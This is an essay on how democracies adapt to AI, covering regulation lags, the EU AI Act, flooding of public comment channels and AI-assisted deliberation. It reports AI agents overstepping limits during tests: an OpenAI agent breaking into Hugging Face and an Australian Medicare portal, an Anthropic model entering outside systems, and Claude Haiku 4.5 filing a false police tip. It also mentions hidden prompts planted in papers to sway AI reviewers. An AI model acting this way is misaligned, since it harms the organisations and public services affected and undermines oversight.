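Democracies have seldom agreed on new rules before they needed them. They created new institutions in response to railways, industrial cities and large regulatory agencies, but usually decades after people began to demand them, and often only after a scandal or a lost election. If institutions change as slowly in response to AI, many of the new rules will be written for systems that people no longer use.

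### Three earlier redesigns

The first American passenger railway opened in 1830. By about 1870, many Midwestern farmers could ship their grain on only one railway, which could charge them more for a short journey than it charged on longer routes where it had competitors. The Grange, a farmers' movement, campaigned for limits on rates, and several states passed laws to regulate them. In October 1886, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wabash v. Illinois* that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders, which left much of the traffic without a regulator. Less than four months later, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first independent federal regulatory agency. In 1897, the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates, and Congress did not grant it that power until 1906.

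In industrial cities, many voters were vulnerable to pressure from employers and party bosses. British voters declared their choice aloud, and Americans used ballots that the parties printed, often in recognisable colours. The Chartists, a British working-class movement, demanded a secret ballot in 1838. Parliament introduced it in 1872, after it had given many urban workers the vote and an inquiry had documented intimidation in the 1868 election. Most American states followed between 1888 and the mid-1890s.

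Party bosses also rewarded their supporters with government jobs. A bill to fill American federal posts by competitive examination reached Congress in 1865 but did not pass. In 1881 a man who believed he was owed a government job shot President James Garfield, and in 1882 the Republicans lost the House of Representatives. They now had a reason to protect their appointees from a future Democratic president, and Congress passed the Pendleton Act in January 1883. The act initially covered about a tenth of federal jobs, including those in the largest post offices and custom houses.

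The third case fits less closely, because the Great Depression did as much as technology to multiply American agencies. Congress set up regulators for radio in 1927, stock trading in 1934 and civil aviation in 1938, and each largely devised its own procedures for writing rules and judging cases. The American Bar Association formed a committee on the problem in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed a strict bill in 1940, and World War II delayed another attempt. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider public comments, and set common rules for challenging their decisions in court.

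| New form | Organised demand | Law | Years between | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission | about 1870 | 1887 | 17 | A court ruling that disabled state regulation |
| Secret ballot in Britain | 1838 | 1872 | 34 | More urban voters and evidence of intimidation |
| Merit-based civil service in the United States | 1865 | 1883 | 18 | An assassination and an election defeat |
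| Administrative Procedure Act | 1933 | 1946 | 13 | A long fight over the powers of the new agencies |

The starting dates are matters of judgement. Counting from the first railway gives 57 years for the commission, and industrial cities have no single starting date. The table also leaves out reforms that people demanded but never got, so it probably makes democracies look quicker than they are.

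These reforms were slow mainly because the people who had to approve them benefited from the old arrangements, the "Catch-22" that Mulgan describes. The ideas already existed. The Australian colony of Victoria had a working secret ballot in 1856, sixteen years before Britain. British officials recommended competitive examinations in 1854, but the government waited until 1870 to require them for most posts. The reforms could also do harm. Several southern US states used the secret ballot to exclude voters who could not read it, many of them Black.

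### The EU's AI Act

The European Union (EU) has moved faster than that with AI:

- April 2021: the European Commission proposed the AI Act, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations.
- December 2023: negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal.
- August 2024: the Act came into force, with most of its duties delayed.
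- August 2025: the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.
- August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules.

The whole process took just over five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). But the Act is a smaller change than the secret ballot, because it regulates a product through an office inside the existing Commission and leaves elections, courts and parliaments as they were.

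Its first test came almost at once. During security tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies voluntarily gave the European Commission's AI Office some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January.

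*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, since both happened during tests. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face is a real-world platform. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned pilot much better than an escape.

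Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. If the EU's courts read the exemption broadly, legislators will have to amend the Act, and AI models could change a great deal before an amendment passes. Congress took nine years to restore the powers that the Supreme Court had removed from the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1897.

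### What Australia did not know

A legislature can't respond to an event it hasn't heard about. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

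Emails and text messages released in parliament show how the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline, which gives these delays:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (12 August at the latest) | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency (10 September) | at least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials knew | 9 |
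| Total | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and test runs. It then waited to tell the agency because it wanted to give a complete account, and later said it should have shared its early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they read it about 36 hours after it arrived.

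The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure of the incident "inadequate", and it also criticises the government. Officials had rehearsed for malicious attacks, and their procedures were not designed to identify an incident with no attacker. Because they were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its policy implications early on.

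On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that could fine AI companies, and standards that would require them to report such incidents rapidly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is a proposal to make it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Legislation should follow in 2027. In November it was unclear whether the breach had broken any existing law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

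This is a quick response by any historical standard, and Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor, so Australia was warned without much harm. But a reporting duty would remove only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to notify the government within three days of recording the breach, the total would have fallen from 92 days to about 66. For most of those 66 days, the company itself had no record of what its agent had done. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they run, and the government would need staff available to receive the reports.

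### Designs that shorten the lag

Legislators can also decide in advance when or how a rule will be revised. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the time institutions have to adjust may shrink from decades to years, and several existing designs could save some of that time.

The simplest is a date by which a law must be renewed or reviewed. Under an expiry clause, like the one that might have ended Zambia's repressive laws, a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, while a review clause keeps the law in force but requires someone to re-examine it. The main risk of an expiry clause is that deadlock or lobbying will end a useful protection. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Laws that protect citizens are therefore safer with a review clause.

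In a trial zone, often called a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a few participants work under different rules for a limited time and observes the results. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. A benefits agency could similarly try a new appeals procedure in one district. But participants tend to be willing and well prepared, so a rule that works in the trial may fail elsewhere. People who live in the zone may also lose a protection that everyone else keeps, unless they can choose the old procedure.

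A legislature can also pass a safeguard in advance that takes effect when AI reaches a stated capability. The AI Act has a similar rule, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so gives its developer extra duties, once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. But computing is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and better training methods let smaller models do more, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Testing capabilities directly would be more accurate, provided that governments can see the results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose similar triggers for AI that courts and agencies use.

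Standing reform bodies save time by working on proposals between crises. They can have a draft ready when a scandal makes politicians willing to act, as British officials did in 1854. One such body is the Administrative Conference of the United States, which Congress created in 1964 to study how federal agencies work and suggest improvements. But these bodies have no voters of their own, and their funding is easy to cut. Congress stopped funding the conference in 1995, and it did not reopen until 2010. Requiring parliament to debate each proposal within six months would make a reform body harder to ignore, but parliament could repeal the requirement.

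Regions can try different rules at the same time, and others can copy what works. The secret ballot spread this way, from Victoria to Britain to Massachusetts, where legislators adopted it in 1888 after watching it work abroad for decades. Copying is slower than national legislation but gives later adopters better evidence. This approach fails when the problem crosses borders, as American states found with railway rates. A state can decide how its courts use AI, but it can do little about an agent that a company runs in another country.

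### Speed and executive power

The quickest way to change a rule is usually to let a minister or an agency change it without asking parliament. The AI Act allows the Commission to move the computing threshold, and the European Parliament or the member states can object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This is reasonable for a technical number, which legislators would struggle to keep up to date. The same method is riskier for larger questions, such as who may run a political chatbot.

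Hungary is a warning about emergency powers. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, its parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June but also passed a law making it easier for the government to take similar powers again.

Even well-meant powers can be too vague. Australia's planned standards would make companies report "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. A regulator needs some freedom to interpret that phrase, because nobody can list every way an agent might go wrong. But a government that disliked a chatbot's answers about its record could use the same freedom to repeatedly investigate the company.

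The United States gave its agencies power but didn't agree on common limits until 59 years after the first commission. A better design would set the limits at the start. For example, a minister could suspend an AI system immediately, but the order would lapse after 90 days unless parliament approved it, and the company or anyone who relied on the system could challenge it in court. The law could also confine this emergency power to the government's own systems and the companies that build models, so that any restriction on what citizens may say or publish would still require ordinary legislation. These limits would cause little delay in a real emergency. But they depend on a working parliament and courts, and a country without those should be wary of creating emergency powers at all.

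### Testing institutions by simulation

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose testing institutional designs before adopting them, using AI agents to simulate public comment systems, regulators and deliberative forums. They would ask, for instance, how many submissions officials can receive before they can no longer pick out the useful ones, or how the range of opinion changes when most participants rely on the same model. They accept that such simulations inherit the biases of the underlying models, and want researchers to calibrate the results against real institutions.

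In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) built a small society of this kind from 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media outlet and a mediator. Each had an invented life story, with traumas, fears and hidden aims. Over ten rounds they debated, passed laws and faced two crises: a 40 per cent budget shortfall and a water shortage with rumours of corruption.

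The design varied three things, each with two settings:

- **Electoral system**: first-past-the-post or proportional representation.
- **Charter**: a minimal set of weakly enforced rules, or a fuller one that required leaders to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first.
- **Debate**: unmoderated, or led by an AI mediator who looked for compromise.

The main measure was a "power-preservation index". Software scanned the agents' speeches, bills and news reports for language about, for example, silencing the opposition or suspending civil liberties, and gave more weight to severe cases. The index averaged 1.85 with the minimal charter and free debate. It fell to 0.92 with the fuller charter, and to 0.45 with both the fuller charter and the mediator. The number of policies enacted rose from two to nine.

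Three choices with two settings each make eight combinations, but the published results cover only three, all with first-past-the-post. Readers therefore can't tell from them how proportional representation would perform, or whether the mediator would have helped under the minimal charter. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times and that an index based on fixed rules can miss subtle manipulation.

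A larger problem is that the researchers wrote the charter's principles into the instructions of the agents who held office, so the fall from 1.85 to 0.92 may mainly show that language models follow instructions. A constitution can't control human politicians so directly. Fidesz's legislators knew Hungary's constitution well and used that knowledge to take over the court. The index also counts words, so an agent that seized power while using polite language would have scored well.

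The simulated citizens are weak evidence about real ones for other reasons, which adding more agents would not fix. All ten ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and giving them different life stories probably does not make them disagree as ten people would. None of them could lose a home, go to prison or get tired of politics. The model was also trained on a great deal of text about how mediation is supposed to calm a debate, and may simply reproduce that pattern.

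Simulation is more convincing when it doesn't have to model human behavior. Predicting a backlog of appeals takes little more than arithmetic. AI agents could also search a draft constitution for loopholes. For example, an agent told to capture a court by lawful means might find that a two-thirds majority could change the nomination rules and then add four seats. A lawyer can check that route against the text, and if it is legal, the flaw is real even if the agent behaves nothing like a politician. A search that finds no loopholes is much less conclusive, because a governing party with eight years and a staff of lawyers may search more thoroughly.

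## Whether public channels can withstand machine-written submissions

While a legislature spends years on new rules, its agencies still have to handle what people send them. Much of it comes through public input channels, the procedures citizens use to address the state, such as consultations, petitions, appeals, records requests and court filings. Many of these channels have no formal limit on volume because the effort of writing used to limit how much people sent.

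### What effort used to do

The effort of writing limited the number of submissions, and it also indicated how strongly the writer felt about an issue. Most people know little about most policies, so politicians have good reason to respond to those with strong views. Kreps and Kriner (2023) explain in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that letters have long helped politicians identify them.

Suppose a council plans to close a clinic and raise a parking charge. When a letter takes two hours to write, 200 people write about the clinic and 10 about parking. Once AI can draft a letter in a minute, 3,000 people write about each. Every letter is lawful and states a real resident's sincere opinion, but the council can no longer tell from the letters which change would hurt people more. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state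 senator and former mayor, asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

The council also has far more to read. If an official needs ten minutes for each letter, the original 210 took 35 hours to read and 420 hours to write. The new 6,000 take 1,000 hours to read and only 100 to write, so reading now takes ten times as long as writing, when it used to take a twelfth as long. Residents who fear nobody will notice their letter have a reason to send several, which slows the channel for everyone.

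### What has happened so far

In June 2025 Southern California's air pollution regulator voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software. A consultant with industry ties had hired the company, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The regulator contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied said they had not written to it.

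Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and the regulator did not conclude that AI had written them. Nobody has shown that the emails changed the result, though the vote would have tied if one member had switched sides.

Washington State had a larger case in February 2026, when its legislature considered an income tax on millionaires. An online form reportedly collected more than 100,000 names in opposition, and The Spokesman-Review found that the form did not appear to verify anyone's details. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, reports that the names included dozens of leaders of unions that supported the tax, and a state senator who said she had not consented.

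April Berg, the committee's Democratic chair, called the system "easy to manipulate" in Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that earlier that month, after a Senate hearing on the same bill, Republican senator John Braun rejected claims that bots were responsible and wrote that the legislature blocks them. Wilson describes the campaign as apparently the first of its kind to use an AI-backed system. But registering takes only a name, contact details and a position, which a much simpler program could supply.

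The clearest evidence about workload comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes a 2023 IRS proposal on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments, some from people who said they had used AI. Officials can save time by grouping identical comments, but AI words the same point differently for each person. The IRS has no way to identify comments written with AI, and its lawyers say it must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it.

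Even so, IRS officials said they had enough staff at the time and that the comments did not substantially change their timetable. A proposal on clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments, many prompted by interest groups that gave their members templates, so agencies can receive a large response without AI. GAO still thinks the IRS risks being unprepared for the next large response and recommends a policy on mass and AI-assisted comments. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every federal agency a year to adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments.

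Evidence from other channels is thinner. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many records requests to Maricopa County, Arizona, that staff had to neglect election work to answer them, but the activists did this without today's AI. In court filings, the documented problem is false citations more than volume. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. Judges and opposing lawyers have to look up invented precedents, which takes longer than generating them.

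A submission may also have no person behind it. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, one of several unintended actions that Anthropic found when it reviewed its tests and internal use. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". One false tip is not a burden, but many could be, because detectives can't safely ignore a channel that might help them identify a murderer.

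### Ballot initiatives

In some countries and US states, citizens can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI will make these initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, organising supporters and tailoring arguments to individual voters. Altman values initiatives as "safety valves" for public frustration, but fears that large numbers of them would leave too little time for discussion. The essay describes a hypothetical European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts a mass deportation law and runs the signature campaign in days.

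That scenario is fictional, and signatures are harder to automate than comments. A proposed statute needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach California's 2026 ballot, and officials check signatures against voter records. AI can write the proposal overnight and identify likely supporters, but each supporter still has to sign. Such checks are imperfect, and forgery doesn't require AI. By 2024, Swiss prosecutors were investigating claims that paid collectors had forged signatures.

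If AI helps more initiatives qualify, voters will run short of attention before officials run short of time. Someone with five hours to study a ballot can give half an hour to each of ten measures, but only seven and a half minutes to each of 40. According to democracy.community's *Will AI Produce a Permanent Plebiscite?*, Altman's remedies include a cooling-off period and a watermark on political documents written with AI. A cooling-off period would give voters longer to study each measure but would not reduce the number of measures. A cap on measures per ballot would reduce it, but officials would need a fair way to decide which measures to postpone.

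### A filter that catches 95 per cent

The obvious defence is software that removes machine-written submissions. For example, an office might be able to read 400 items a day but receive 300 genuine items and 10,000 synthetic ones, which nobody wrote or asked for on their own behalf. If a filter catches 95 per cent of the synthetic items and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the genuine ones, 500 synthetic items and 294 genuine ones get through. The table compares this with a stricter filter.

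| Filter | Synthetic items sent | Synthetic items caught | Genuine items rejected | Total passed | Synthetic share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10,000 | 95% | 2% | 794 | 63% |
| Strict | 10,000 | 99% | 10% | 370 | 27% |
| Strict | 20,000 | 99% | 10% | 470 | 43% |

The basic filter is very accurate but still passes 794 items, nearly twice the 400 that the office can read. If staff pick 400 at random, they will read about 148 genuine items, fewer than half of those that people sent. The strict filter passes few enough for the office to read but turns away 30 genuine people every day. The sender can then double the output at almost no cost and overload the office again.

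Real filters also become less accurate when someone paraphrases or lightly edits the text. More importantly, they test whether a machine wrote the text, and a claimant with a real grievance may ask a chatbot to draft an appeal. The office instead needs to know whether a person is behind each item and how many items that person has sent, and the wording can't reliably show either.

### What the alternatives cost

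Each of the main remedies shuts some people out, and a determined sender can get round each of them to some extent.

| Remedy | Who may lose access | How a sender can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated triage | People whose case or wording is unusual | Learn what the software ranks highly, or hide instructions in the text |
| Fees | People with little money | Pay them |
| Rate limits | People with good reason to write often, such as reporters | Use many accounts or recruit many people |
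| Personhood credentials | People without identity documents or a suitable device | Buy, borrow or steal credentials |
| Structured voting on statements | People whose problem does not fit a short statement | Vote through fake accounts |
| Random selection | Everyone who is not drawn | Bribe or coach the people selected |

**Automated triage** uses software to sort submissions before officials read them. American agencies already do this. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether commenters support a proposed rule. The law requires agencies to reason their way to a decision, which is hard to show if nobody can explain how the software sorted the comments. Senders can also try to manipulate the software. In 2025, Nikkei reporters found research papers containing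 hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

Using software to group similar comments works best when an agency wants arguments rather than a head count. Ten thousand comments on a rule may make only a dozen separate points, and officials can answer a dozen points properly. They could also publish the groups, so that people could see where their comment went and object if the software had misread it. Grouping doesn't work for benefit appeals, because each claimant has a separate case.

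Fees replace some of the effort that AI removes from taking part, but they are a poor substitute. At $5 each, 10,000 comments would cost $50,000, which an industry group might pay to defeat a rule, while a poor resident might not pay for even one. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunals in 2013, and claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017 because they kept people from getting justice.

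**Rate limits** restrict how often each person can submit. California adopted a loose one in SB 1159. The bill passed 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system does not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. People may still use AI to take part if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person took part.

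The law rightly restricts pretence and volume but not help with writing. But it sets no numerical limit, so agencies will have to decide whether 50 records requests in a month is ordinary. A reporter investigating a police force might need that many. The law would also allow 10,000 people to each use AI to send one comment.

Academic publishing has already tried stricter limits. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. arXiv said in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

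October has an extra day, so the daily rise was only about 1 per cent, and submissions might have grown faster without the cap. But 21,076 people could submit 42,152 papers by sending two each, and co-authors can presumably take turns. A cap like this stops one person from sending 50 papers but does little when many people each send slightly more than before.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors accountable for their submissions. For the 2027 conference, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, nobody may submit more than five, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Authors may use AI, but the organisers say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

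The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Requiring names and videos evidently did not keep the total down, though it may help reviewers tell who understands their own paper. The same rule would be riskier for citizens. Researchers usually want their work to be known, but a tenant complaining about a landlord or a nurse reporting a hospital may stay silent if the complaint is public.

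### Proving that someone is a person

A rate limit works only if the office can count people, and one person can open hundreds of email accounts. **Personhood credentials** are meant to solve this without revealing anyone's name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe digital proofs that would work as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The check relies on something that happened offline, such as an appointment or the issue of a passport.
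2. The person keeps the credential on a phone. To send a comment, they use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The comment site sees a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person returns, so it can count their comments. Other sites see different pseudonyms, and neither the sites nor the issuer can link them through the credential.

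Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body can lock people out. Each issuer would give a person only one credential, but someone who used five issuers could have five. This weakens the limit slightly, but one person still could not pose as thousands without other people's credentials.

Suppose that 20 people send all 10,000 synthetic items to the invented office. If the office accepts one item a day for each credential, and each person has only one, it will receive at most 320 items and can read them all. But a credential does not show that its holder wrote or even read the submission. If 10,000 people rented out their credentials for $2 each, a campaign could send its 10,000 items for $20,000. Adler and colleagues expect such "authentication farms" to emerge if services set no limit on how often people can use a credential. Bot operators already pay people a fraction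 of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

Some people would have no credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents and then dismiss what they say online as the work of bots. An agency that adopted credentials would therefore need to keep another way for people to make submissions, such as a staffed counter.

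The design assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break advanced cryptography. The second assumption looks less safe than it did in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses and told the US government about them before publishing the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* in December 2026. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but any credential system should be able to replace its cryptography quickly.

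### Asking different questions, or different people

An agency can also replace open comments with **structured voting**, the method Polis uses. Officials might then read 200 short statements and a summary of the votes on them instead of 10,000 letters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider this far more resistant to flooding than open comments, but only if the participants are real people.

Fake voters could do particular damage to a system that looks for agreement between groups, because a measure designed to protect minorities could let an invented minority block a statement. Suppose there are two real groups, and 65 per cent of each group supports a statement. The software multiplies the shares, giving a score of 0.42. If a few hundred fake accounts vote alike, the software may treat them as a third group. If only 5 per cent of them support the statement, its score falls to 0.02.

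**Random selection** is the hardest remedy to flood, because the agency chooses whom to ask. A council could ask 400 randomly chosen residents about the clinic and the parking charge. If they all answered, the result would usually be within about five percentage points of the whole town's view, however many letters the council received. It could also ask how much each change would affect them, which the effort of writing in used to indicate. People who refuse to take part would skew the result, and an online panel that anyone can join would not give the same protection.

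Opinion polls are also limited because, as Kreps and Kriner point out, most people know little about specific policies. A citizens' assembly gives its members time to learn, but even a well-informed sample can miss a problem that affects 30 people in a town of 100,000. A council therefore still needs an open channel for facts and arguments, even if it stops treating the number of letters as a measure of opinion.

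An appeals office has fewer choices, because it can't poll the public about whether one claimant is owed money or hear only a random selection of cases. Personhood credentials would remove fake claimants, but most appellants already have to identify themselves. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a month, and AI raises the share of refused claimants who appeal from 8 to 40 per cent. Appeals rise from 800 to 4,000. If half of the extra 3,200 succeed, the agency was previously wrongly refusing at least 1,600 people a month who didn't appeal. Getting those decisions right the first time would reduce the backlog without preventing anyone from appealing.

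## Whether citizen deliberation works at scale and carries power

Choosing people by lot protects a consultation from flooding, but the result is useful only if the participants agree on something, the government acts on it, and everyone else accepts it. Supporters of new procedures hope AI will let far more people deliberate than a meeting room can hold. That would help people reach agreement, but it would not by itself make a government act.

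### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known test of AI in deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It combines two language models with a voting rule:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
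2. One model drafts several group statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. The other model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging from what that person wrote.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning drafts, which members rank for themselves.
5. Members criticise the top statement. The machine writes and ranks new drafts in response, and members choose between the original statement and the revised one.

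The voting rule matters because the most popular first choice can be a bad summary of a group. Suppose five people have these predicted rankings:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Vote at 16 in all elections | Vote at 16 in local elections only | Keep the age at 18 |
| 2 | Keep the age at 18 | Vote at 16 in local elections only | Vote at 16 in all elections |
| 1 | Vote at 16 in local elections only | Vote at 16 in all elections | Keep the age at 18 |

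Only one of the five people ranks the local-elections draft first, but three prefer it to voting at 16 in all elections, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. The machine picks that draft because it uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups liked.

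*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, mostly in April and May 2023. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while people took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. A sample chosen to resemble the UK population gave similar results.

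These are good results for a 15-minute exercise, but 56 per cent is a modest lead. The human mediators were ordinary participants, and professionals might have done better.

The machine also had an unintended bias. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minority views too much weight. A designer can correct this by changing the voting rule, or can deliberately give minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system let researchers make the political choice between counting everyone's preferences equally and considering only those of the unhappiest member.

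Some philosophers object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's point that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A group that can't agree may learn more from a clear account of its disagreement than from a statement vague enough for everyone to sign.

### What more participants add

The Habermas Machine could in principle take in a million opinions, but its participants write to the machine and do not talk to one another, so adding people does not add conversation. Participants also have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this effort as the real limit on scale. The paper proposes AI representatives that would deliberate for people, though people who sent one would have little chance to change their own minds.

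Polis requires less of each person, who only has to respond to short statements with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software forms groups by placing people who vote alike close together on a map and then dividing the map, so it doesn't need to know anyone's party, age or income.

To find statements that bridge the groups, the software multiplies the groups' shares of agreement. It first adjusts each share for small numbers by adding one to the agreements and two to the votes. If only three people in a group have voted on a statement and all of them agree, the group's share is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, instead of 1. Participants can't reply to one another, which prevents quarrels but also leaves out their reasons.

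The largest recent trial of this method in the United States was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents submitted about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes, and AI software summarised the results. More than half of the ideas drew agreement from at least 80 per cent of voters. That is encouraging in a polarised country, but the residents had not chosen between the ideas, and a council can't carry out 2,000 of them at once. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, argues that most such platforms offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools".

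People may also be reluctant to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected the AI-run discussion to be of lower quality. The study measured only expectations, which might change once people try such a discussion. But if people who distrust AI stay away, a larger discussion could represent the public less well than a small one.

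### Taiwan's law on fraudulent advertising

Supporters often cite Taiwan as proof that deliberation with digital tools can produce a law that works. Scammers there were using fake videos of famous people to advertise bogus investments. On 23 March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs brought 447 people together online in 44 groups for an afternoon. In July parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which made advertising platforms responsible for keeping scams out.

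Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time of the assembly, says more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the resulting package and the others could live with it. Tang also says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025 and calls the problem "all but solved".

The figure matches one in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *114年度施政績效報告*, its performance report for 2025. In the worst week of 2024, the ministry's scans found 38,139 advertisements that impersonated someone. In December 2025 the average was about 2,278 a week, 94 per cent lower. But comparing an average with the worst week exaggerates the change. If the scans had found 10,000 in a typical week of 2024, the fall would have been 77 per cent. The scans also miss advertisements from scammers who have learned to avoid them.

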